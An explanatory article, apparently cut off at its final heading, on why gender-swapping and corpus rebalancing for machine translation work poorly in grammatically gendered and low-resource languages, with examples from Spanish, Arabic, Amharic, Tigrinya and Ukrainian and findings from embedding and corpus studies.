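# Limits of data-centric gender bias mitigation in low-resource and grammatically gendered languages

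## Translation systems, grammatical gender and mitigation through data

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one language into another. Languages differ in how much they reveal about a person's gender, so a translation system often has to supply a gender that the source sentence leaves out. English "my friend" must become *mi amigo* (a man) or *mi amiga* (a woman) in Spanish. Systems often choose wrongly, and they err towards the masculine far more than towards the feminine, a pattern researchers call gender bias. A common remedy is to change the sentences that a system learns from. Researchers developed this remedy largely on English, which marks gender on few words and has more digital text than any other language. It works less well in languages that mark gender on many words and have little digital text.

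The usual neural translation model learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Given an English sentence, the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next in the Spanish one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the word the human translator chose becomes more probable. For a source sentence x and a translation made up of the words y₁ to yₙ, training maximises this sum over millions of pairs:

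log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The training loss does not distinguish a rule of Spanish grammar from a pattern in the corpus. Suppose nine in ten doctors on the Spanish side are *médicos* and one is a *médica*. Where the English sentence gives no other clue, the model does best by assigning the masculine form a probability of about 0.9. But at translation time a system normally looks for the most probable sentence, so it can easily use the masculine form in all ten cases.

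Women uttered only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a widely used corpus of European Parliament debates, according to *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021), a survey of the field by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues. Large language models learn to translate differently, mostly from text in single languages, sometimes with parallel sentences added later. Yet *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (2025), a review of 133 papers by Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, found general agreement that these models, whether proprietary or open, still reproduce stereotypes and default to masculine forms.

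### How languages mark gender

The 2021 survey sorts languages into three groups by how they mark gender. Turkish is a genderless language, which means it marks gender only in a few words, such as kinship terms. "He is a good friend" and "she is a good friend" are therefore both *O iyi bir arkadaş* in Turkish. *Translate With Care* (2025) lists Finnish, Persian and Indonesian alongside Turkish. English marks gender mainly on pronouns, so the two English sentences differ only in "he" and "she".

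Spanish has grammatical gender, a system in which every noun belongs to a class such as masculine or feminine and other words change form to match it, which is called agreement. A good friend is *un buen amigo* if he is a man and *una buena amiga* if she is a woman, so the article, adjective and noun all change. For objects, the class is mostly arbitrary (the word for "moon" is masculine in German and feminine in French), but for people it normally follows the person's gender.

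A system that translates from English into Spanish has to choose a gender for almost every person in the text and mark it on several words in the same sentence.

### Ignored gender and guessed gender

Translation systems sometimes get a person's gender wrong even when the source sentence states it. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, gave Google Translate the sentence "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen." The Spanish output had a masculine baker, *el panadero*, followed by the feminine pronoun *ella*. The system translated the pronoun correctly but lost the coreference, the relation between words that refer to the same person. A reader of the Spanish would have to conclude that a woman other than the baker was making the mess.

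Other sentences are ambiguous sources, which do not specify a person's gender, so the system has to guess. "The doctor had been busy" could refer to a man or a woman, but a Spanish translator with only that sentence has to choose one. Ambiguous sources are very common in genderless languages. In February 2025, both DeepL and Google Translate turned the Finnish *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja* into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse," although *hän* covers both genders. Each English sentence is an acceptable translation on its own, and the bias lies in the pattern of guesses.

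Better training sentences might teach a model to translate gender correctly when the source states it. If the source is ambiguous, however, no amount of training data can determine the correct gender, because the sentence doesn't specify one.

Both errors take people time to correct. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) asked 88 people, most of them professional translators and the rest high-school students, to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. For each output sentence, one person made any changes needed for it to refer to a woman, and a different person did the same for a man. Across six samples of 250 sentences each, this took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes for the feminine versions and 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine ones. Editors made 12.7 changes per hundred words in the feminine versions and 4.0 in the masculine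 ones, most of which needed no correction.

The gap was smallest where the English stated the gender. In an Italian sample with such sources, feminine editing took 36% longer than masculine editing. In another Italian sample, also from Wikipedia biographies but with ambiguous sources, it took almost three times as long. Under a pricing scheme based on the number of edits, the researchers estimated that the same Italian material would cost about €203 in the feminine and €177 in the masculine. Where translators charge by the word, the customer pays the same for both and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

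### WinoMT, BLEU and chrF

Most of the evidence on mitigation comes from a test called WinoMT, which Stanovsky and colleagues assembled from two earlier English test sets. It has 3,888 sentences, nearly all of which mention two people by occupation and contain a pronoun that refers to one of them. A typical pair runs:

- The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because **she** was helpful.
- The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because **he** was helpful.

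The test concerns the housekeeper. The version with "she" is stereotypical, because most housekeepers in US labour statistics are women, and the version with "he" is anti-stereotypical. Men and women appear in almost equal numbers, and a further 240 sentences have a neutral pronoun.

Scoring takes three steps. The system under test translates every sentence, an alignment program finds the word in the output that corresponds to "housekeeper", and a morphological analyser, which splits a word into its dictionary form and grammatical features, identifies that word's gender. The method needs no human translations, but it does need a good analyser for the target language, which limits the choice of languages. When native speakers checked a sample of the automatic gender labels, they agreed with 87% of them, compared with 90% agreement among themselves.

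Three numbers come out of this. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the person has the right gender. The other two are gaps:

ΔG = F1 for masculine people − F1 for feminine people

ΔS = accuracy on stereotypical roles − accuracy on anti-stereotypical roles

For women, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of women whom the system rendered as feminine and the share of its feminine renderings that were correct. Values near zero are best for both gaps. Stanovsky and colleagues computed ΔS from F1 scores too. Saunders and Byrne's *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) and *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) use accuracy instead, so figures from different papers aren't always exactly comparable.

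A system can have a large ΔG and a ΔS of zero, or the reverse. If a system translates everyone as masculine on a test with equal numbers of men and women, its accuracy is 50%. Its F1 is about 67 for men and zero for women, which gives a ΔG of about 67. But its ΔS is zero, because it is right for half of the stereotypical roles and half of the anti-stereotypical ones. Saunders and Byrne therefore warn against reading much into a low ΔS when accuracy is poor. In the original tests, Microsoft Translator showed the opposite pattern when translating into German. Its accuracy of 74.1% was the best in the study and its ΔG was 0.0, but its ΔS was 30.2, which means it relied heavily on stereotypes even though it didn't favour men overall.

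Most of the 2019 results were much worse than that, with Google Translate at 53.1% for Spanish and 39.6% for Italian. More recent figures for Italian are higher but still low. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, tested three openly available models and found accuracies between 42.6% and 60.9%. The best model got both the "she" sentence and the "he" sentence right in 38% of pairs, and the worst in 6%. Since only the pronoun differs within a pair, these models mostly weren't using it reliably.

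Reducing gender bias can also lower overall translation quality, so papers report general quality scores alongside WinoMT. BLEU measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. chrF does the same with sequences of characters, so a correct stem with a wrong ending gets partial credit. Neither is much use for detecting gender errors, because writing *amigo* for *amiga* counts as only one wrong word in BLEU and one wrong letter in chrF. In the post-editing study, the feminine–masculine gap in BLEU correlated only weakly (−0.19) with the gap in the number of edits people had to make.

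### Changing what the model learns from

Data-centric mitigation reduces bias by changing a model's training data rather than its design or how it produces output. It takes four main forms.

The most obvious way to reduce gender bias through data is to collect more text about women or by them. Marta Costa-jussà and Adrià de Jorge, for instance, used Wikipedia biographies to build a dataset with as many feminine references as masculine ones. Resampling repeats some of the feminine sentences in an existing corpus, or drops some of the masculine ones, to improve the balance. Counterfactual data augmentation, or gender-swapping, adds copies of existing sentences with a person's gender changed, so a corpus containing "the woman cleaned the kitchen" would also contain "the man cleaned the kitchen".

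The remaining method, fine-tuning, leaves the original corpus unchanged and trains the finished model further on a smaller, gender-balanced set of chosen examples. Saunders and Byrne wrote their set from a single template, "The [profession] finished [his/her] work." With 194 professions, this produced 388 sentences, compared with 17.6 million sentence pairs in the original training data for German. The known risk of training on such a narrow set is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses general ability.

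*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses a wider classification that includes gender tagging, in which a label on the source sentence gives the model the speaker's gender. Tagging can work well, but someone has to supply the label for every translation.

### Why swapping worked in English

Gender-swapping has the best early record of the four, all of it on English. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied programs that decide which words in a text refer to the same person. Given "The doctor ran because he is late," such a program scores the link between "doctor" and "he". The score should stay the same when "he" is changed to "she", but it didn't, and the researchers measured bias as the average difference across occupations.

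Their remedy was a list of word pairs (he and she, king and queen, actor and actress) and a script that swapped each word for its partner throughout the training data. The script left gendered words alone when they referred to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth did not become King Elizabeth. It also distinguished the two uses of "her", so that "her teacher was proud of her" became "his teacher was proud of him", an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019). Training on the originals and the copies together reduced the bias measure from 3.00 to 1.03 in one program, while its score on the ordinary task went from 67.2 to 67.4. Without the copies, bias grew during training as the model's error fell, as one would expect if bias is a regularity that helps with prediction.

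Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, independently arrived at much the same method. In their training corpus, more than 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun were male. In their best-known result, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 27.2 points to 2.1 in a neural system, but this combined swapping with replacing names by codes and using word representations that contain less gender information. Results on their development data roughly separate the effects. Replacing names reduced the gap from 26.6 points to 21.3, and adding the swapped copies reduced it to 5.9, so swapping appears to account for much of the reduction.

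Swapping gendered words is simple in English because few words carry gender. In "The doctor ran because he is late," only "he" does, so replacing it with "she" gives a correct sentence about a woman. For each training example (x, y), Lu and colleagues add a new example (c(x), y), where c swaps the gendered words in the input x and the correct answer y stays the same. This works when y records which words refer to the same entity. In translation into Spanish, however, y is a sentence whose articles, nouns and adjectives must also change to match the person's gender. Saunders and Byrne considered it beyond the scope of their paper to develop a robust way of swapping the gender of several people at once in an inflected language, along with the matching parallel text.

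### Scarce data and rich grammar

These methods are harder to apply to languages that are low-resource or morphologically rich, two properties that are often confused. A low-resource language has little usable digital text and few language-processing tools, however many people speak it. A morphologically rich language has many forms of each dictionary word, marking features such as gender, number and person. Funding can increase the amount of digitised and annotated text, but it can't change a language's grammar.

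Spanish has grammatical gender and plenty of data. Saunders and Byrne trained their English–Spanish system on 10 million sentence pairs from the United Nations alone. Amharic, a Semitic language with tens of millions of speakers in Ethiopia, also has grammatical gender but has little data. *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (2023) treats Bengali as low-resource, but Bengali pronouns don't distinguish men from women. A language can also have rich morphology without grammatical gender. Finnish and Turkish have many endings, but each uses a single pronoun for "he" and "she".

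The hard part of gender-swapping in Spanish is making every affected word agree, but good analysers and large corpora help. Amharic grammar poses the same kind of problem, but far fewer of these resources are available, and a shortage of sentences about women is harder to make up from a small amount of text.

Research has concentrated on the easier language pairs. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review, 58 included translation between English and German, 47 English and French, and 46 English and Spanish. Outside the 25 most studied pairs, each pair appeared in one or two papers.

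## How grammatical gender spreads through a sentence

The English sentence "The German engineer is very skilled" fits a man or a woman without any change. Spanish needs two versions, which Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, use to explain why swapping single words fails:

- **El ingeniero alemán** es muy **experto**. (a man)
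- **La ingeniera alemana** es muy **experta**. (a woman)

Four of the six words change. The noun *ingeniero* becomes *ingeniera*, and the article and both adjectives change to agree with it. Agreement depends on grammatical links rather than distance, so *experto* changes even though it comes after the verb. The verb *es* ("is") and the adverb *muy* ("very") stay the same.

If a program replaces only the noun, the result is *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*, which is ungrammatical. Four of its words have masculine and feminine forms, and only two of the 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations are correct. A program that chose each form independently with 95% accuracy would get all four right in only 81% of such sentences (0.95⁴).

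Changing every gendered word in a sentence doesn't work either, because some of them have nothing to do with the person. "The engineer closed the door" is *La ingeniera cerró la puerta* for a woman and *El ingeniero cerró la puerta* for a man. The first *la* changes, but the second stays, because *puerta* ("door") is always feminine. Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, give a Ukrainian sentence that mixes the two kinds of word more thoroughly. It means "The experienced doctor entered the first renovated room", and the doctor is a woman:

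| Ukrainian word | Meaning | Agrees with | If the doctor is a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dosvidchena* | experienced | doctor (feminine) | *dosvidchenyi* |
| *likarka* | doctor | (the noun itself) | *likar* |
| *zaishla* | entered | doctor (feminine) | *zaishov* |
| *u* | into | nothing | *u* |
| *pershyi* | first | room (masculine) | *pershyi* |
| *vidnovlenyi* | renovated | room (masculine) | *vidnovlenyi* |
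| *kabinet* | room | (the noun itself) | *kabinet* |

To change the doctor's gender correctly, a program has to work out which adjectives describe the doctor and which describe the room.

Even a full grammatical analysis sometimes doesn't show which words must change gender together. In *Él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("He is an engineer and a writer"), both nouns refer to the same man, so both must change to make the sentence about a woman. But Spanish grammar doesn't require two nouns joined by "and" to share a gender, since an engineer and a writer can be different people. As Zmigrod and colleagues point out, a program needs coreference information to determine that *escritor* must become *escritora* here.

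### Verbs and attached pronouns

Languages also differ in which words show agreement. Hebrew marks gender on verbs, but its word for "the" is the same for both genders. "The engineer wrote" is *ha-mehandes katav* for a man and *ha-mehandeset katva* for a woman. Rules for Spanish therefore have to cover articles and adjectives, while rules for Hebrew have to cover adjectives and verbs.

Arabic marks gender on nouns, adjectives and verbs, and combines it with three numbers: singular, dual (exactly two) and plural. Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2021), in *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0*, list six basic forms of the word for "nurse":

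| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| One | *mumarriḍ* | *mumarriḍa* |
| Two | *mumarriḍān* | *mumarriḍatān* |
| Three or more | *mumarriḍūn* | *mumarriḍāt* |

Arabic also writes object pronouns as part of the verb. "I respect you" is *aḥtarimukum* when addressed to a group of men and *aḥtarimukunna* when addressed to a group of women. A program that only looks for separate pronouns won't find these gendered ones.

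In Amharic, "the" is an ending on the noun, and this ending shows gender. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation for Amharic, Tigrinya, and Afaan Oromoo* (Sewunetie, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from Google Translate. "The doctor is coming" became *dokteru eyemet'a new*, with a male doctor, and "The nurse is coming" became *nerswa eyemet'ach new*, with a female nurse. The nouns *dokter* and *ners* can each refer to a man or a woman. The gender is in the endings *-u* (masculine) and *-wa* (feminine) and in the verb, so a list of paired occupation words would not capture it.

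### Eight Amharic translations of one English sentence

"The nurse helped the doctor" mentions two people and states the gender of neither. Sewunetie and colleagues give eight Amharic translations, shown here with hyphens inside the verb to separate its parts:

| | Nurse | Doctor | Form used for the doctor | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | man | ordinary | *nerswa hakimun redta-w-alech* |
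| 2 | woman | woman | ordinary | *nerswa hakimwan redta-t-alech* |
| 3 | woman | man | respectful | *nerswa hakimun redta-chew-alech* |
| 4 | woman | woman | respectful | *nerswa hakimwan redta-chew-alech* |
| 5 | man | man | ordinary | *nersu hakimun redto-t-al* |
| 6 | man | woman | ordinary | *nersu hakimwan redtwa-t-al* |
| 7 | man | woman | respectful | *nersu hakimwan redtwa-chew-al* |
| 8 | man | man | respectful | *nersu hakimun redtwa-chew-al* |

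(The paper's note on the eighth version calls the doctor female. This appears to be a slip, because *hakimun* is the masculine form and the paper translates the verb as "he helped him".)

All three words depend on somebody's gender. *Nerswa* is a female nurse and *nersu* a male one. *Hakimun* is a male doctor and *hakimwan* a female one. The final *-n* in both forms marks the doctor as the person being helped. In the ordinary versions, the verb depends on the gender of both people. In version 1, *redta-…-alech* shows that a woman helped, and the *-w-* in the middle means "him".

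Making the nurse a man (compare versions 1 and 5) or the doctor a woman (versions 1 and 2) therefore changes two words, one of which is the verb. In the respectful versions, the attached pronoun *-chew-* is the same for a man and a woman, so versions 3 and 4 have identical verbs and only the noun's ending shows the doctor's gender.

In January 2024, Google Translate produced *nerswa hakimun redtalech*, which follows stereotypes by making the nurse female and the doctor male. The translation also leaves out the attached pronoun, which the paper treats as a separate error.

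The number of versions follows a general rule. If a sentence mentions k people of unstated gender, and the target language has to mark each of them as masculine or feminine, there are

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᵏ

possible versions, because each person's gender is independent of the others'. The nurse and the doctor give 2² = 4. The choice between an ordinary and a respectful form for the doctor doubles this to eight. Amharic verbs also have a respectful form for the person acting, so allowing respect towards the nurse as well could raise the total to 16.

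The k in this formula counts people rather than words. "An engineer and a writer" has two versions if it describes one person and four if it describes two. The total grows quickly, to 32 versions for five people and 1,024 for ten. (The formula also assumes two genders. Ukrainian speakers who identify as non-binary generally use plural pronouns, according to Ivanovs and colleagues, which adds a further option.)

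Swapping everyone's gender therefore misses some combinations. Suppose a corpus contains version 1, with a female nurse and a male doctor. The swap produces version 6, with a male nurse and a female doctor. Neither sentence has two women or two men. To cover those cases, a program has to change one person's gender at a time and leave the words that refer to the other unchanged.

### Speakers and listeners

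A translation system can sometimes use English "he" and "she" to infer the gender of a person being talked about, but "I" and "you" don't show the gender of the speaker or listener. Alhafni and colleagues give the example "I am a doctor and you are a nurse", which has four Arabic translations because the doctor can be *ṭabīb* or *ṭabība* and the nurse *mumarriḍ* or *mumarriḍa*. Translation systems often produce *ṭabīb* and *mumarriḍa*, a male doctor speaking to a female nurse, which is wrong if the doctor is a woman or the nurse is a man.

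The problem isn't limited to occupations. "I'm sorry, you're going to have to leave", from the same researchers' corpus of subtitles, also has four versions:

| Speaker | Listener | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| man | man | *āsif, yajib an tarḥal* |
| woman | man | *āsifa, yajib an tarḥal* |
| man | woman | *āsif, yajib an tarḥalī* |
| woman | woman | *āsifa, yajib an tarḥalī* |

The adjective "sorry" agrees with the speaker, and the verb "leave" agrees with the listener. The English sentence contains no gendered words, so the word-pair script that Lu and colleagues wrote for English would leave it unchanged. WinoMT wouldn't detect an error here either, because it checks only the gender of occupation nouns.

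English "you" also doesn't show how many people the speaker is addressing. "You are ready" has six Arabic translations, one for each combination of two genders and three numbers.

### Why lists of word pairs break down

In several of these languages, the form of a word doesn't reliably indicate a person's gender, so a program that used a longer list of masculine and feminine forms to handle all this could still get the gender wrong.

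The Arabic ending *-a* normally marks a feminine singular noun, such as *mumarriḍa*, but *khalīfa* ("caliph") is masculine, and so is *ʿabāqira* ("geniuses"), the plural of *ʿabqarī*. Adjectives describing several non-human things are always feminine singular. "A new book" is *kitāb jadīd*, with a masculine adjective, but "new books" is *kutub jadīda*, with the form used to describe one woman. Counting feminine adjectives in an Arabic corpus is therefore a poor way to measure how much of it is about women.

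Arabic spelling can also hide gender completely. "What's your name?" is pronounced *mā ismuka* to a man and *mā ismuki* to a woman, but people normally leave out the short vowels in writing, so both look the same. This can be convenient in a translation, because each reader will supply the right vowel, but it is a problem for a program that needs to label the sentence by gender. Spelling mistakes make labeling harder still. Alhafni and colleagues cite an error rate of about 23% for unedited Standard Arabic, and the feminine singular ending is among the most common sources of error.

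An Amharic word can be ambiguous in a similar way. Written *gizat* can mean "territory", or it can be a verb with an attached feminine pronoun, meaning "you should buy from her" or "you should rule her". *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages* (Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) used a morphological analyser that lists the possible readings but doesn't use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

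In other cases, a word has more than one counterpart in the other gender. The Italian feminine plural *delle* ("some" or "of the") corresponds to the masculine *dei* or *degli*, depending on the sound that follows. *Delle maestre* ("some female teachers") becomes *dei maestri*, but *delle amiche* ("some female friends") becomes *degli amici*.

Amharic and Tigrinya, another Semitic language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, can use gender to show size. "The big car" is masculine in Amharic, *tilliqu mekina*, while "the small car" is feminine, *tinnishwa mekina*. In Tigrinya, a wide road is masculine and a narrow one feminine. The Amharic endings are the same *-u* and *-wa* that distinguish a male nurse from a female one, so a program that took every *-wa* as a reference to a woman would wrongly count phrases like "the small car". Nigatu and colleagues suggest that grammar may become entangled with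 stereotypes here, because the feminine is associated with smallness.

Rules for one Ethiopian language don't necessarily work for its neighbour. In Amharic, *temare* means "he learned" and *temarech* "she learned", while *temaru* can mean "they learned" or refer respectfully to one person of either gender. Tigrinya's respectful forms do distinguish gender:

| | Ordinary, one person | Respectful, one person | Group |
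|---|---|---|---|
| "he came" / men | *metsiʾu* | *metsiʾom* | *metsiʾom* |
| "she came" / women | *metsiʾa* | *metsiʾen* | *metsiʾen* |

When referring to a respected person, a translator can leave gender off the verb in Amharic but not in Tigrinya. The Tigrinya verb *metsiʾom* can refer to one respected man or to a mixed group. A gender-swapping program should change it to *metsiʾen* when it refers to the man, but leave it unchanged when it refers to a man and a woman, because the group is still mixed after both genders are swapped.

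Finally, some words have no accepted form in the other gender. French *médecin* ("doctor") has only one form. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 58 occupations with separate masculine and feminine forms in Spanish but only 23 in French. Usage can also change. Ukrainian has traditionally used the masculine as the default for professions, but feminine job titles have become more visible in recent years, so older text gives a model fewer examples of them. Some of the translations that Ivanovs and colleagues examined had a feminine adjective next to a masculine job title.

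Names can have the same gap. The Amharic man's name *Mengistu* ("his government") has no female equivalent, although Amharic grammar would allow one.

The opposite mismatch occurs too. French *une sentinelle* ("a guard") is feminine even if the guard is a man. Its articles and adjectives are also feminine because they agree with the noun, so their forms don't indicate the guard's gender.

### The gender of objects

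Most nouns don't refer to people. Spanish *mesa* ("table") is feminine, like *mujer* ("woman"), but this doesn't reflect a stereotype about either. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, points out that inanimate things have no natural gender and that their grammatical gender therefore can't be used to measure social bias.

The difficulty is that language models learn both kinds of gender from the same text. Researchers have studied this mainly in word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) learned from the words that appear near it. Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. Researchers measure this similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

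Italian adjectives and participles agree with the noun's gender, so masculine and feminine nouns appear near different word forms. *Viaggio* ("journey") is masculine and appears near *lungo* ("long") and *durato* ("lasted"), while *gita* ("trip") is feminine and appears near *lunga* and *durata*. If a program treats each spelling as a separate word, the two nouns have less in common than their meanings suggest. In English embeddings, "journey" is among the ten nearest neighbours of "trip", but in Italian embeddings, *viaggio* is not among the ten nearest neighbours of *gita*, most of which are feminine.

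Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, measured the effect on 529 pairs of inanimate nouns. They subtracted the average similarity of different-gender pairs from that of same-gender pairs. They used English translations of the same pairs as a baseline, since the meanings alone could produce some difference.

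| Gap in similarity | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| After removing gender from surrounding words | 0.013 | 0.043 |
| English translations of the same pairs | 0.009 | 0.043 |

A common way to remove bias from English embeddings is to find the direction that separates "he" from "she" and delete that component from words that should be neutral. When Gonen and colleagues applied this to the Italian nouns, the component became zero, but the gap only fell from 0.057 to 0.049, a drop of about 17% of the excess over English. Nouns of the same gender were still close together because agreement affected more than one direction.

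Changing the training text worked much better. For Italian, the researchers put all the words around the nouns into the feminine and left the nouns unchanged. For German, they replaced the surrounding words with their dictionary forms (lemmas). These changes removed 92% of the excess gap in Italian and all of it in German, and the new embeddings also matched human judgements of word similarity slightly better.

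But the method took careful work with a morphological analyser for each language. The Italian analyser, for instance, gave *delle* and *dei* different lemmas, so the researchers had to pair such words by hand. Before these and other corrections, the reduction was only 35% in Italian and 12% in German. It would be hard to repeat the method in a language whose analyser is less reliable.

Independent evidence also points to agreement as the cause. In *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, Veeman and Basirat (2020) trained a classifier to predict a noun's gender from its vector in Swedish, Danish and Dutch. Its accuracy fell sharply when they removed articles and similar markers from the text used to make the embeddings. Danish nouns are either "common" or "neuter", classes that don't separate men from women, so social stereotypes can't be the main explanation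 in Danish.

### Separating grammar from stereotype

The same mixing makes ordinary bias tests misleading. In English embeddings, "nurse" lies towards "she", which researchers take as a sign of bias because the word should be neutral. Spanish *enfermera* ("female nurse") also lies towards the feminine side, as it should, because the word refers to a woman.

Zhou and colleagues therefore estimated two directions in Spanish and French embeddings. They obtained the direction for people's gender, d, from pairs such as *hombre* ("man") and *mujer* ("woman"), and the direction for grammatical gender, g, from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. The cosine between the two was 0.389, so they overlapped without being the same. The researchers then removed the overlap:

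d′ = d − (d · g) g

Here d · g is the inner product, which measures how far d points along g. On the resulting direction d′, most of the plotted words for objects, such as maps and spoons, lay near zero, while male and female job titles lay on opposite sides of zero.

For a pair of job titles, they defined bias as a lack of symmetry. Let s(w) be a word's average similarity to male words minus its average similarity to female words. The bias of a pair is then

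| |s(masculine form)| − |s(feminine form)| |

If *doctor* scored 0.10 and *doctora* −0.10, the bias would be zero. If *doctora* scored −0.25 instead, the bias would be 0.15. In the actual embeddings, feminine job titles tended to lie further from the neutral point than masculine ones. When the researchers aligned Spanish embeddings with English ones, *abogado* ("male lawyer") was also closer to "lawyer" than *abogada* ("female lawyer"). This asymmetry is a real bias, and it resembles the masculine default in translation, where the masculine form is the usual translation of the English word.

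Grammar can easily mask such differences. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that grammatical gender had a larger effect on the embeddings than topical bias did, although replacing words with their lemmas may weaken both effects.

Researchers have also tested whether a noun's gender affects which adjectives people choose. In an experiment by Boroditsky and Schmidt, German speakers described bridges with stereotypically feminine adjectives and Spanish speakers with stereotypically masculine ones, matching the gender of *Brücke* and *puente*. Later studies failed to replicate the result. *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) found a statistical link between nouns' gender and the words used with them, but this could be because a noun's meaning influences both.

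*The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) tested that explanation on Wikipedia text in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Its model estimates how likely an adjective a would be if every noun had gender g but kept its meaning n:

p(a | do(G = g)) = Σₙ p(a | g, n) p(n)

The sum runs over all noun meanings, so the comparison doesn't depend on which things are masculine or feminine. With meaning held constant, the effect of gender on adjective choice was close to zero and not statistically significant. The study reduced adjectives to their lemmas, which removed agreement endings from the comparison. Together with the Italian and German results, this suggests that the grammatical gender of nouns for objects enters embeddings mainly through the forms of nearby words, and much less through writers describing feminine objects in feminine terms.

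Language models may still make such associations. *What an Elegant Bridge* (2024) asked a model to describe nouns in several languages and found that the model used some adjectives mostly for masculine nouns and others mostly for feminine ones. The Wikipedia study found a similar correlation before it controlled for meaning, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that grammatical gender causes it.

The evidence is more direct for nouns that refer to people. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) tested three image generators on words whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as *une sentinelle*. Masculine nouns for stereotypically feminine roles or traits produced men in 73% of the images with an identifiable gender, compared with 22% for the English equivalents. Feminine nouns for stereotypically masculine roles or traits produced women in 38%, compared with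 28% in English. The articles and adjectives in the prompts agreed with the noun, so the prompts contained several gendered words, though none determined the person's gender.

Newer language models give a word a different vector in each sentence, which makes the separation harder. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tested such models in Spanish and French, using nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns per language. They got the cleanest estimate of grammatical gender from short, neutral template sentences. Wikipedia sentences brought in other associations. They argue that some of these are cultural, such as the links Spanish writers often make between *luna* ("moon", feminine) and softness, and between *sol* ("sun", masculine) and strength. Social associations can therefore attach to a noun's grammatical gender,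 even though that gender is not itself a social bias.

Xiao and Li also criticise EuroGEST, a test of gender stereotypes in 30 European languages, for treating grammatical gender and people's gender as the same thing. A test that does this could give a language a higher bias score simply because its grammar marks gender on more words.

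## What low-resource corpora contain and what rebalancing them costs

Rebalancing a corpus starts from the sentences already in it, but researchers have seldom looked closely at those sentences in low-resource languages. Nigatu and colleagues examined them for Amharic, Tigrinya and Afan Oromo, a Cushitic language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Afan Oromo marks gender on fewer words than the other two, and it does so with endings, as in *sooressa* ("rich man") and *sooretti* ("rich woman").

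The training data came from No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a 200-language project whose programs mined the web for sentences that looked like translations of each other. The researchers chose this data because it was the largest training set they found for each language. They also examined three small test sets, FLORES, HornMT and MAFAND, each with about 2,000 sentences per language.

### Topics, names and verbs

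To find out what the text was about, the researchers used a topic model, which groups words that often occur in the same sentences. They set it to produce 50 groups per language, and native speakers named each group after reading its most typical words.

| | Amharic | Afan Oromo | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs in the NLLB data | 16.14 million | 3.23 million | 1.39 million |
| Topics about religion | 12% | 8% | 20% |
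| Topics about politics | 8% | 22% | 14% |

No other subject reached 6%. The percentages count topics rather than sentences, so 20% for Tigrinya means ten topics out of 50. Over 93% of the translation datasets the researchers found for these languages contained religious text, partly because scripture exists in many languages and is easy to align verse by verse.

They then trained a program to find people's names, and native speakers labelled a sample of the names as typically male, typically female or neutral. The share of female names was below 20% in every dataset, ranging from 7.74% in the Amharic part of MAFAND to 18.98% in the Afan Oromo NLLB data. In the Amharic and Tigrinya NLLB data, most of the frequent names came from religious texts, so adding more scripture would mostly add the same people. The sample included every name that occurred at least 100 times but only 200 of the rarer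 ones, so these figures don't give the exact share of women among all the people mentioned.

For verbs, the researchers used HornMorpho, a morphological analyser for languages of the Horn of Africa. Masculine verbs outnumbered feminine ones in every dataset, by up to 72 percentage points. If every verb is one or the other, a 72-point gap means 86% of verbs were masculine and 14% feminine. The gaps were wider in Amharic and Tigrinya than in Afan Oromo.

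The verb figures are approximate. HornMorpho was so slow that the researchers limited the NLLB analysis to 260,000 distinct words in Amharic, which took 28 hours, and 300,000 in Tigrinya. They counted each distinct form once, however often it occurred. When HornMorpho listed several readings of a word, they took the first. A manual check of the 20 most frequent verbs in each dataset suggested that most errors labeled neutral verbs as feminine, so the real gap between masculine and feminine verbs may be wider. But a masculine verb doesn't always describe a man. Its subject can be a big car in Amharic or a mixed group in Tigrinya.

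### Wrong languages and abusive content

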